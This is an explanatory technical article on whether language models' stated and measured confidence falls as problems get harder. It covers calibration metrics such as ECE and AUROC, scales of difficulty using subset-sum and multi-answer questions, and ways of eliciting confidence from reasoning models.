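# Does a reasoning model's confidence fall as problems get harder? How to test it, and what the tests have found

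## What it means for confidence to track difficulty

If asked, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will estimate the probability that its answer is right. Researchers call this estimate the model's confidence. It is useful only if it drops on problems the model is likely to get wrong.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample puzzle from MuSoBench, its test built from problems with many solutions. The puzzle gives ten whole numbers (8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45, 48) and asks for every subset that adds up to 62. There are five: 14+48, 22+40, 8+14+40, 8+16+38 and 8+14+18+22. Suppose a model gives only the two pairs and states its confidence as 95%. Both pairs are correct, but the reply contains only two of the five valid solutions, a recall of 40%, so the model's confidence should have dropped. This reply is invented,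 but Guan and colleagues report that models asked to list all answers usually produce a few and then assert that no others exist.

A confidence is the probability, stated by the model or computed from its outputs, that some specified event holds, such as the answer being correct or the list being complete. Whether 95% is a bad number depends on the event. It is fine as the chance that each listed pair really sums to 62, but badly off as the chance that the list is complete. When the model gives the figure in words or as a number on request, it is a stated confidence (many papers say "verbalized").

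### Calibration, overconfidence and ECE

One answer isn't enough to judge whether a model's confidence was right, because a model that gives 95% should still be wrong one time in twenty. The standard check, which comes from weather forecasting, compares stated probabilities with outcomes over many cases. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities the forecaster gives. On a plot of the observed share of rainy days against the stated probability, the points then lie on the diagonal.

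For neural networks, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the same condition as

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. No practical system achieves this, so the useful measure is how far a model's confidence is above or below its accuracy.

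Overconfidence is mean confidence minus mean performance, so a negative result means the model is underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

The trouble with a signed average is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops them from cancelling. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and performance in each group, throws away the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

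ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |perfₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, and perfₘ and confₘ are the average performance and confidence in that group. On questions with one right answer, performance is the share answered correctly. Guan and colleagues use recall instead, because their problems have many right answers.

For example, suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence on eight and gets six of those right, and it gives 40% confidence on the other two and gets one right.

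| Group | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Confidence minus performance | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 90% | 6 (75%) | +15 points | 0.8 | 12 points |
| Low | 2 | 40% | 1 (50%) | −10 points | 0.2 | 2 points |

The ECE is 12 + 2 = 14 points, or 0.14. Adding the signed gaps instead gives 12 − 2 = 10 points of overconfidence, which matches the difference between the average confidence of 80% and the accuracy of 70%. A group of two answers is too small to support conclusions about a real model. Neither calculation accounts for how hard the ten questions were, and ECE has other limits too.

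### Short and long reasoning

A model's confidence in its answer may depend on how much reasoning it did first. Since the early 2020s, users have gotten better answers from language models by having them write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. These chains now come in two broad styles.

The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes short reasoning as a sequence of steps with three restrictions: the number of steps has a low limit, each step leads only to the next one, and the chain never revisits a step. Long reasoning allows far more steps, lets several continuations branch from one step, and can go back to check or replace earlier steps.

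On the puzzle above, a model might write a short chain, noting that 48 needs 14 and that 40 needs 22, and then finish. In a long chain, it might return to 40, find that 14 and 8 also make 22, move on to 38, try 25, find that nothing completes it, and then recheck the sums before answering. Besides being longer, the second chain includes exploring, verifying and backtracking. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this "slow thinking" in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, and treat it as what separates reasoning models, which developers train to produce such chains, from ordinary instruction-tuned models.

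Reasoning models and chat models are hard to compare fairly when they are trained separately. If the reasoning model is better calibrated, the cause could be its longer chain of thought or any other difference between the two. Hybrid models help because they have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such family. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by starting the model's reply with an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its answer as though it had already finished thinking. Many open models now offer the choice, including 13 of the 21 open multimodal models (ones that take images, sound or video as well as text) in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which have an official thinking mode.

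Turning thinking off can change more than the reasoning, even when the weights stay the same. Qwen's developers also trained the non-thinking mode on separate examples, so each mode has its own learned behavior. There is also more than one way to turn thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* compares the official off setting with a thinking prompt that contains an empty thought. The two prompts are identical in the Qwen3.5 models. In several other models they differ by a flag or a line of instructions, and those models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought than with the official off setting.

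Performance also differs between modes, sometimes by a lot. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents with unequal information must work out a protocol, tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on the same 216 episodes at three thinking settings. The model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and 59.7% with no cap. A model that always gave 80% confidence would look far better calibrated with no cap, even though its confidence never changed. So when long reasoning narrows the gap between confidence and performance, it matters which of the two changed.

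### Three questions about the same numbers

A model's confidence can be good in three different senses, and a model can do well in one and badly in the others.

*Is it right on average?* The signed gap answers this for a whole test, and ECE answers a stricter version, group by group.

One test of a model's confidence is whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, which Yoon and colleagues describe as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it takes no account of whether the numbers themselves are too high. A model that gives 95% whenever it is right and 94% whenever it is wrong ranks its answers perfectly, even though every answer it gives 94% is wrong. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared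 methods of extracting a confidence from reasoning models and found a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, with the methods that did best at one tending not to be the best at the other.

A model's confidence tracks difficulty if it falls by the right amount as problems get harder. Good calibration over a whole test does not guarantee this. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but that doesn't make them a good forecaster. Similarly, suppose a model gets 95% right on the easy half of a test and 45% right on the hard half. If it gives 70% confidence on every question, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, so its overconfidence and ECE are both zero. But it is 25 points underconfident on the easy half and 25 points overconfident on the hard half.

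The remedy is to require calibration at each difficulty level separately, and Dawid's main theorem gives some support for this. It lets a critic pick almost any test set of days, provided the critic decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known, using only information the forecaster also has. A coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect his average forecast to match the observed frequency on that set too, in the long run. The set of all hard problems seems to qualify. But Dawid's forecaster is an idealised reasoner, and a solver with limited computation may not be able to tell how hard a problem is. The ten integers in the puzzle fix the number of solutions at five, but a model that has not done the search may have no quick way to tell five from fifty.

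If a model's accuracy drops from 95% on easy problems to 45% on hard ones, calibrated confidence drops by the same 50 points. If confidence drops only from 95% to 85%, it has moved in the right direction but is still 40 points too high on the hard problems. If it barely moves while accuracy collapses, the model is persistently overconfident. Confidence can also fall by the right amount but start too high. If it falls from 90% to 50% while accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, the model responds correctly to difficulty but is 30 points overconfident on easy and hard problems alike.

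In one small medical example, the three questions have different answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on diagnostic cases under varying conditions. In most conditions the model was right every time, with a mean confidence typically between 75% and 85%, so on average it was mildly underconfident. When a case combined moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting information pointing towards depression, accuracy fell to 44.4%, but mean confidence fell only to 72.8%. Within that condition, the model was still slightly more confident in its correct answers (76.25%) than in its incorrect ones (70.0%). The condition had only nine trials, four right and five wrong, so the exact size of the gap between confidence and accuracy means little, but the gap was not visible in the overall average.

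A test also has to specify whom a problem is harder for. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in its own answer from a problem's difficulty for some population of solvers. It measures difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get the problem wrong. A model much stronger than that group would be right to stay confident on problems that most of the group gets wrong, since its own chance of success is hardly lower on them.

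A model can solve a hard problem by luck. The small model Qwen3-8B correctly answered a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the reference models failed. Bao and colleagues then gave it the same problem in seven other forms with the same meaning. It chose the correct option twice, chose a wrong one three times, and gave no valid answer twice. High confidence on the original wording would have seemed justified by the result, but it would still have been too high. A test of tracking therefore compares confidence with success rates over many problems at each level of difficulty.

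### Where the number gets used

Confidence is mostly used to decide who should handle a problem next. Guo and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis system, which should hand over to human doctors when its confidence is low. Michael and colleagues mention autonomous systems that need to detect when they are too uncertain to act. A user who sees 95% next to two subsets will probably not look for the other three.

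Such rules usually set a confidence threshold, which works well only if the model's confidence is accurate on hard problems. The model that gives 70% on everything has a perfect ECE, but a rule that sends anything below 80% to a person would send every question, including the easy half that the model answers almost perfectly. With a threshold of 60%, no questions would go to a person, and more than half the answers on the hard half would go out wrong. If the model gave 95% on the easy half and 45% on the hard half, either threshold would send only the hard half to a person.

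Models make more mistakes on harder problems. Bao and colleagues sorted 200 problems into four bands of difficulty, which they defined as the rate at which models fail a problem. They then compared the average accuracy of two smaller models, from the Gemma and Phi families, with that of the stronger GPT-5.4. The smaller models got none of the 33 hardest problems right and all of the 95 easiest, partly because of how difficulty was defined. Handing problems over to GPT-5.4 helped most in the second-hardest band, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 68.6%. In the hardest band GPT-5.4 still failed two problems out of three, and on the easiest problems handing over lowered accuracy by 6 points. A system that pays for the stronger model only where it helps therefore has to identify problems in the middle of the range, which it cannot do from a model's confidence if that confidence is equally high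 on every problem.

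## Choosing a scale of difficulty, and what confidence should do along it

To test whether confidence falls on harder problems, a researcher first has to rank the problems by difficulty. For problems with several valid answers, the number of answers can serve as a scale, since a program can often count them exactly. Whether more answers make a problem easier or harder depends on whether the model has to find one valid answer or all of them.

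### Search space and solution set

In the subset-sum puzzle, the solver looks for subsets of 18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22 and 8 that add up to 62. The solver can include or leave out each of the ten numbers, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 1,023 without the empty one. These combinations are the search space, and the five that add up to 62 are the solution set.

The two sizes can change separately. With the same ten numbers, the search space is always 1,023 subsets, but a target of 137 has eight solutions and a target of 8 has one. Adding 100 to the list roughly doubles the search space, to 2,047 subsets, but a target of 62 still has five solutions because 100 is already over the target.

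Neither size determines how hard the puzzle is. The target of 8 has the smallest solution set, but the answer is obviously the number 8 by itself. The search space can also overstate the work. Since 62 is even and the only odd numbers in the list are 25 and 45, a solution must contain both or neither. Together they make 70, which is too much, so a solver who notices this can drop both and has only 255 subsets left. Even two puzzles with the same counts can differ in difficulty. The ten numbers total 274, so the numbers left out of a solution for 62 add up to 212. A target of 212 therefore also has exactly five solutions, but they contain six to eight numbers each instead of two to four, so there is more adding to get wrong.

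Counting solutions therefore works as a scale only if the problems at different levels are otherwise alike, at least on average.

### When one valid answer is enough

Suppose a model only has to produce one valid subset. A solver that tries 100 different subsets at random from the 1,023 has a 9.8% chance of finding a solution if there is only one. With five solutions the chance is 40%, and with eight it is 56%. Success becomes more likely as the number of solutions in the same search space grows, so confidence before the search should rise too.

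Anyone can check a subset in this puzzle by adding it up, so once a model has found 22+40, it should be nearly certain of that answer however many other solutions exist. A model answering a factual question from memory usually has no such check, so its confidence should still depend on the number of valid answers even after it has replied.

Another argument needs no assumptions about how the model searches. If one question asks for someone who won an award between 1990 and 1992, and another asks for a winner between 1990 and 1995, every right answer to the first is also a right answer to the second. Any given answer is therefore at least as likely to be right on the second question as on the first. So if a model's confidence is coherent, its confidence in its best answer can't be lower on the second question.

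Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, test whether a Qwen reasoning model follows this rule, using two-step questions that each have a single right answer. They compare the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the answer to the first. Getting the whole question right implies getting the second step right, so confidence should be at least as high on the second step. But when they measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, it was lower on the second step in 31% of cases. The model's stated confidence rarely broke the rule, which Matta and colleagues attribute to its being so close to 100% on both questions that it had little room to differ.

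### When the model has to find them all

Now suppose the model must list every solution. If there are s solutions and it finds each one independently with probability q, then

P(list is complete) = q × q × … × q = qˢ.

Expected recall is simply q, whatever the number of solutions. The table puts the two kinds of task side by side, for problems with 1,023 candidates. (The rows for 50 and 100 solutions stand for other problems of that size, since no target for these ten numbers has so many.)

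| Valid solutions | 100 random tries include at least one | List is complete, if q = 95% | Expected recall, if q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 40% | 77% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 8% | 95% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.6% | 95% |

A model that replies "95%" to all of these problems is perfectly calibrated if the number refers to its recall. If it refers to completeness, the model is 18 points overconfident on a problem with five solutions and over 94 points overconfident on one with a hundred. To keep completeness at 77% with a hundred solutions, it would need a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

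Real solvers don't find solutions independently. In the puzzle, 8 and 14 make 22, so a model that notices this can turn 22+40 into 8+14+40. If a model ran a flawless systematic search 95% of the time and found nothing otherwise, its completeness would be 95% for any number of solutions. If instead its misses overlapped as little as possible, completeness would be 1 − s(1 − q), or zero when that is negative. So with five solutions and q = 95%, completeness lies between 75% and 95%, however the finds are related. With 50 solutions it could be anything from 0 to 95%, and the 8% in the table is only one possibility.

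Differences between problems also matter. Suppose a model finds every solution on half of the problems, and finds each solution with probability 90% on the other half. Its average q is still 95%, but on problems with 50 solutions it gives a complete list about half the time, because it never fails on the easy half.

The probability of finding each solution may also fall as the solution set grows. A model that always stops after finding two correct subsets has a recall of 40% with five solutions and 4% with fifty, so its confidence should fall even if that confidence refers to recall. A cap on reply length, such as the 20,480 tokens Guan and colleagues allowed, can have the same effect.

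For nested questions, though, the direction holds even without independence. A list with every winner from 1990 to 1995 also has every winner from 1990 to 1992, so confidence that the list is complete can't be higher on the wider question. The reverse is true when only one answer is needed. Guan and colleagues ask for complete lists and group their problems into levels by number of solutions, although at one point they equate greater complexity with a much smaller solution set.

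### MACE: naming one of several right answers

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested the one-answer case directly with MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions they built. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers, and the model has to name one of them. The questions cover six domains (award winners, office holders, administrative regions, types of number, rivers and languages), with 500 questions per domain for each number of right answers.

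All the questions follow the same pattern. One example is "Name one person who received" a given award between two given years. To add right answers, the researchers mostly widened the range of years, areas or numbers. This comes close to enlarging the solution set within a fixed search space, because the same past winners are candidates whichever years the question mentions. For rivers and languages, they instead named as many as three in one question, for example by asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through.

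A test like this needs a complete answer key, because a right answer missing from the key would be marked wrong. Wang and colleagues took most of their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed 92.4% of the entries with automatic filters. They kept only awards with a single winner each year and no gaps in the record. Ten experts then checked what was left.

The researchers tried 15 ways of measuring confidence across nine models, none of them a reasoning model. The main results are for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and the other models showed similar trends. One measure, agreement, is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the model's answer. In another, a true/false check, the model sees its answer next to other candidates and judges whether its answer is correct.

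| Llama-3.1-70B, all figures in % | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| True/false check with candidates | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

Accuracy rises by 13.7 points from questions with one right answer to questions with six, so calibrated confidence would rise by the same amount. Agreement instead falls by 15.4 points, going from 3.3 points above accuracy to 25.8 points below it. Stated confidence falls by only 2.5 points, but it is far too high throughout. It exceeds accuracy by 46.8 points at one right answer and 30.6 points at six, and the gap narrows mostly because accuracy rises on the easier questions.

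Accuracy rises less than it would if Llama knew each right answer independently. With a 48% chance of knowing each one, it would know at least one of two answers 73% of the time, and at least one of six 98% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 55.4% with two answers and 61.7% with six. A model that can't name one winner of an obscure award probably can't name the others either, and the average also mixes easy domains with hard ones.

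### Why agreement misleads, and a partial correction

Agreement between samples is a sensible measure when a question has one right answer, because samples that differ can't all be correct. When a question has several right answers, agreement can be much lower than the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues show this with two questions about headache drugs, each of which a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples, or 90% of the time. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model says acetaminophen all 18 times, so agreement is 90%. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, so agreement is 30% if its answer is acetaminophen and 60% if its answer is ibuprofen.

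Measures based on the probability of a single answer have the same problem. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a model dividing its probability equally among N valid answers gives each one 1/N. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in the first token of Llama's answers. Two people shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model asked to name one can start with "Martin" or "Frederick" and be right either way. The entropy of the first token, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, rose from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for questions with six.

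Agreement fell more in the larger Llama model, by 15.4 points against 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the right answers and so alternate among more of them. As evidence, they report that agreement tends to be lower on questions where a model gives reasonable probability to more distinct answers. This negative correlation is strong for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but it is weak for Llama-3.1-70B and almost disappears on questions with six right answers (−0.06). For the smaller Llama, the correlation is positive. The explanation may be right for some models, but the evidence for it in the Llama family is weak.

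Their remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, adds up probability across different answers instead of relying on one. It samples 20 answers, groups those with the same meaning, and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then drops groups below a threshold and sums the rest. Dropping groups turned out to make almost no difference, so the method reduces to

score = Σ p(s), summed over the 20 sampled answers,

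where p(s) is the probability with which the model generates answer s.

For example, suppose a model gives two right answers to one question with probability 45% each. On another question, it gives the same wrong answer half the time and spreads the other half over ten more wrong answers at 5% each. Agreement ranks the wrong answer higher, 50% to 45%. With aggregation, about 18 of the 20 samples on the first question add 0.45 each, for a score of 8.1. On the second question, ten samples add 0.5 each and ten add 0.05 each, for a score of 5.5, so the question with the right answers ranks higher.

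But the correction is only partial. An answer adds its probability every time it comes up, so a single right answer at 90% would come up about 18 times and score about 18 × 0.9 = 16.2, twice the combined score of two right answers at 45% each. These scores also aren't probabilities, so the method can rank answers, but it needs a further step to produce a confidence that can be compared with accuracy.

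Wang and colleagues measure only ranking, using AUROC, on which chance is 50. Over all four kinds of question together, aggregation scores 76.7 for Llama-3.1-70B and agreement scores 75.3. On questions with one right answer, the two are about equal, at 80.5 and 80.2. Mixing in questions with more answers therefore lowers aggregation's score by 3.8 points and agreement's by 4.9, so aggregation prevents only a small part of the drop. On Qwen2.5-32B, a true/false check without the list of candidates scores 77.0, compared with 73.8 for aggregation.

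Goloburda and colleagues found the same weakness with more closely matched questions. They wrote 539 pairs in which one version accepts any of several answers and the other adds clues so that only one fits. They tested 16 confidence measures on five models, again with no reasoning models among them. On average, every measure was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when several answers were valid. Unlike in MACE, accuracy was about the same on both versions, perhaps because the added clues can make the single answer easier to recall.

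An earlier test, *MAQA* (2024), was more favourable to agreement and entropy, finding that both still work when a question has several answers. The difference may come from the task, since *MAQA* questions typically ask for all the valid answers, according to Goloburda and colleagues. If a model names both sides in a civil war every time, its samples match even though there are two right answers.

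### Other scales of difficulty

A puzzle's difficulty can also depend on its number of entities or constraints, which is easy to control but has no fixed relation to the number of solutions. One of Guan and colleagues' timetabling problems has three courses, each with two possible times and a fixed room, so there are eight candidate timetables. Two of the courses share a teacher and can't both take place in slot 4, which leaves six valid timetables. If one of those two courses could only take place in slot 4, there would be four candidates, two of them valid. This extra constraint would make a valid timetable harder to guess, because a random guess would be right half the time instead of three quarters of the time, but it would make the full set easier to list, because there would be two timetables to find instead of six.

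Human ratings work for any kind of question, even when nobody can count the solutions, but they describe difficulty for people. A question about an obscure prize may be hard for almost everyone and easy for a model that had the list of winners in its training data. Ratings also usually come as ranks or labels such as "hard", without a success rate, so they can be used to predict that confidence should fall, but not by how much. Careful design doesn't guarantee that questions will be equally hard for a model. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs to be of comparable difficulty at every answer count, but Llama's accuracy still differed by 13.7 points between counts.

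Bao and colleagues measured difficulty by the failure rate of a panel of models. This gives a success rate, but for the panel rather than the model being tested. The scale also depends on which models are in the panel, and newer ones might solve nearly every problem. A problem with an error in its answer key also looks extremely difficult, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong.

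Judging a problem's difficulty by whether the tested model gets it wrong makes almost any model look overconfident. As Matta and colleagues point out, accuracy on the questions a model got wrong is zero by selection. Even the calibrated model that gives 70% on everything would seem 70 points overconfident on them. Dawid's rule that a critic must choose which days to check before knowing the outcomes excludes this kind of selection. A researcher who wants to use the model's own failure rate can grade the problems with one set of runs and measure confidence and accuracy on another.

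Using questions with known probabilities avoids the problem altogether. Michael and colleagues ask models to predict lifespans, and official life tables give the true chance that a prediction falls within a given range, so confidence has an exact target on each question. This only works for chance events with good records. Whether a subset adds up to 62 is not a matter of chance, and no table gives the probability that a particular model will find one that does.

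### Criteria for choosing

Researchers should identify the event that the confidence refers to before choosing a scale of difficulty, because the event determines how confidence should change along the scale. If they ask for "confidence in your answer" on a list of timetables, without saying whether that means each entry or the whole list, they can't tell whether the model has failed when its confidence stays the same as difficulty rises.

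The levels should also differ as little as possible in anything but the intended difficulty. For subset-sum, a test could keep the same ten numbers, change only the target, and use targets whose solutions are of similar length. Reporting both the size of the search space and the number of solutions would let readers check how the levels differ.

The answer key has to be complete at every level. For a small puzzle, a program can guarantee this by trying every candidate. Completeness is harder to guarantee for factual questions, and the more right answers a question has, the more the key might miss. Missing answers would lower measured accuracy most at the levels with the most right answers, and could hide a real improvement.

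Finally, the model's success rate has to change enough between levels that calibrated confidence would change measurably too. If recall is already 3% at the easiest level, calibrated confidence can fall by at most three percentage points over the rest of the scale. A short trial run at each level before the main experiment would reveal this problem.

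## Obtaining a confidence and saying what it is confidence in

Researchers commonly use five methods to get a model's confidence on each problem in a graded set. The methods differ in how much compute they need and in how they go wrong. They also don't all measure confidence in the same event, which causes the most trouble when the answer is a list.

### Asking for a number after the answer

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer and its confidence in the same reply. Michael and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence from 0 to 1, which their prompt defined as "the probability that your answer is correct". For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for each option and rescaled the probabilities if they didn't add up to 1.

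A model can also state its confidence in a separate step, after it has answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model a question, its options and the model's own earlier answer, then had it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without any reasoning.

Having a model state its confidence as a number takes little extra compute. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, put the compute at 1.7 times that of the answer alone, but their answers were only short labels. After a long chain of thought, the few extra tokens add very little by comparison.

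Stated confidence is usually too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities on the same items. It can also change when the researcher asks again. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), the standard deviation of Claude's stated confidence over repeated requests averaged 2 points on one set of exam questions and 13 points on another, so the number from a single request can be quite noisy.

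A model's reply does not always contain a usable confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that, with a paraphrased prompt, a confidence could be extracted from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on one data set. Dropping unusable replies can distort a test of difficulty, because some difficulty levels may lose more replies than others. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered successfully. That left 995 of 1,000 easy science questions, but only 86 of 230 logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, one of their hardest sets. If the dropped puzzles were the hardest ones, the results for that set describe an easier test than the one the models were given.

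### Round numbers

Models mostly state their confidence in round numbers. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan questions, 91.4% of the figures from chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that between 88.7% and 96.5% of each model's figures were multiples of 5.

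Rounding by itself does little harm to calibration. A calibrated model that rounded to the nearest 5% would never be more than 2.5 points off. On the lifespan questions, Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.063, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded 48.9% of the time and had a worse ECE of 0.098.

The bigger problem is how few values the models use. Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, and got only 79% of those right. Confidence can therefore fall on harder problems only when a model switches from one of its common numbers to a lower one. If a model only ever gives 90% or 95%, its average can't go below 90% however hard the problems get.

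It also leaves few thresholds to choose from. On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half were exactly 95%. Merdjanovska and colleagues could get 97.9% accuracy by rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers. To reach 98%, they had to go to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%.

Two changes help somewhat. Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, and every model's confidence became slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues kept the usual scale but weighted each digit by the probability the model had given it:

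confidence = 10 × (expected tens digit) + (expected units digit).

Suppose a model writes 95 but gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The weighted averages of the digits are 8.7 and 4, so the weighted confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. With this method, rejecting only 28.1% of the answers gave 98% accuracy on the film reviews. But ECE over the four data sets barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the weighting gives finer numbers without making them less overconfident.

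### Asking before the answer

A researcher can also ask for a confidence before the model tries to solve the problem. Bao and colleagues told the model to "Estimate the probability that you would answer the problem below correctly" and to reply with a single integer from 0 to 100. If they couldn't read the reply, they tried up to two other wordings, which told the model not to solve the problem or not to reason.

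A confidence stated before the model attempts a problem is an estimate of the chance that the attempt will succeed. If a model gets a certain problem right on 60% of its attempts, the calibrated confidence beforehand is 60%. Afterwards, if the model can check its work, it might correctly give 95% to a right answer and 10% to a wrong one. A test that compares confidences stated before and after an attempt has to allow for this difference.

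Asking for a confidence before the model solves the problem takes only one short reply, and it avoids the computation of solving when the confidence is low enough to send the problem elsewhere. But the model has to judge difficulty from the wording of the problem, which may not reveal how many solutions there are. A reasoning model may also start solving the problem in its thinking despite the instruction, in which case its confidence was not really given before solving.

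### Token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, the probabilities multiply:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 90% each give 59%, and twenty give 12%. Averaging per token removes this effect, but the average is not the probability of the answer. The order of items in a list is arbitrary, so the probability of a list answer is also split among the possible orders. A model could write the five subsets in 120 different orders.

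A yes/no check, like the true/false check used on MACE, avoids both problems. The confidence is then P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Reading the probability of the answer takes no extra computation, since the model has already calculated it, and the yes/no check takes one more short request. But many commercial services don't release these probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4o, and none from the reasoning model o3.

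Token probabilities have a more serious problem in reasoning models. If a model's chain of thought ends with "therefore the answer should be: C", the model will be almost certain to write C as its final letter, whether or not C is right. The probability of that letter then mostly measures whether the final answer matches the reasoning. Michael and colleagues had planned to use token probabilities alongside stated confidence, and reported them with this warning.

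*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the effect directly in a model that answers questions about images. The researchers took 3,900 questions on which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, covered every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Covering the answer raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model got without any reasoning. Covering the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Since the answers stayed the same, most of the drop in the score with reasoning must have come from the answer appearing in the text. The evidence is less clear for questions that needed mathematics, where covering random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it broke the argument.

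One response is to calculate confidence from the reasoning tokens alone, ignoring the final answer, as *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes. But according to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of what such a filter detects is the length of the chain, which can be measured directly by counting tokens.

### Agreement between samples

Agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, needs no access to the model's probabilities. Semantic entropy is a variant that groups answers with the same meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

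entropy = −Σ (share of group) × log(share of group).

It is 0 when all samples agree. With seven samples that split four to three, it is about 0.68.

Each sample adds computation because a reasoning model has to write a whole new chain of thought. Merdjanovska and colleagues estimate that four samples take four times as much computation as one answer. But using few samples makes the confidence scale coarse, since four can only produce 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

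Agreement among samples mostly avoids the bias from reasoning, because the model reasons from scratch for each sample. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning improved how well agreement among ten samples ranked answers on three of their four data sets. On the fourth, which asks for the breed of a pet, the score fell by about half, from 0.525 to 0.264, so their description of agreement as robust is a little too strong.

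When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, the typical failure is that a model makes the same error in every sample and gets a confidence of 100%. Wang and colleagues measured the opposite failure, in which agreement is low because a question has many valid answers.

### Stability under rewording

A researcher can reword a question, rather than repeat it word for word, and check whether the answer stays the same. Bao and colleagues had a model rewrite each problem in seven ways, such as reordering the premises, turning the problem into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. They used another request to check that each version still posed the same problem. The tested model then answered all seven versions, and they measured stability as the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that matched.

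On the earlier complex-number problem, Qwen3-8B's two right answers form one matching pair and its three identical wrong answers form three, so 4 of the 21 pairs match and stability is 19%. A missing answer never counts as a match, so a model that has trouble with the output format looks uncertain.

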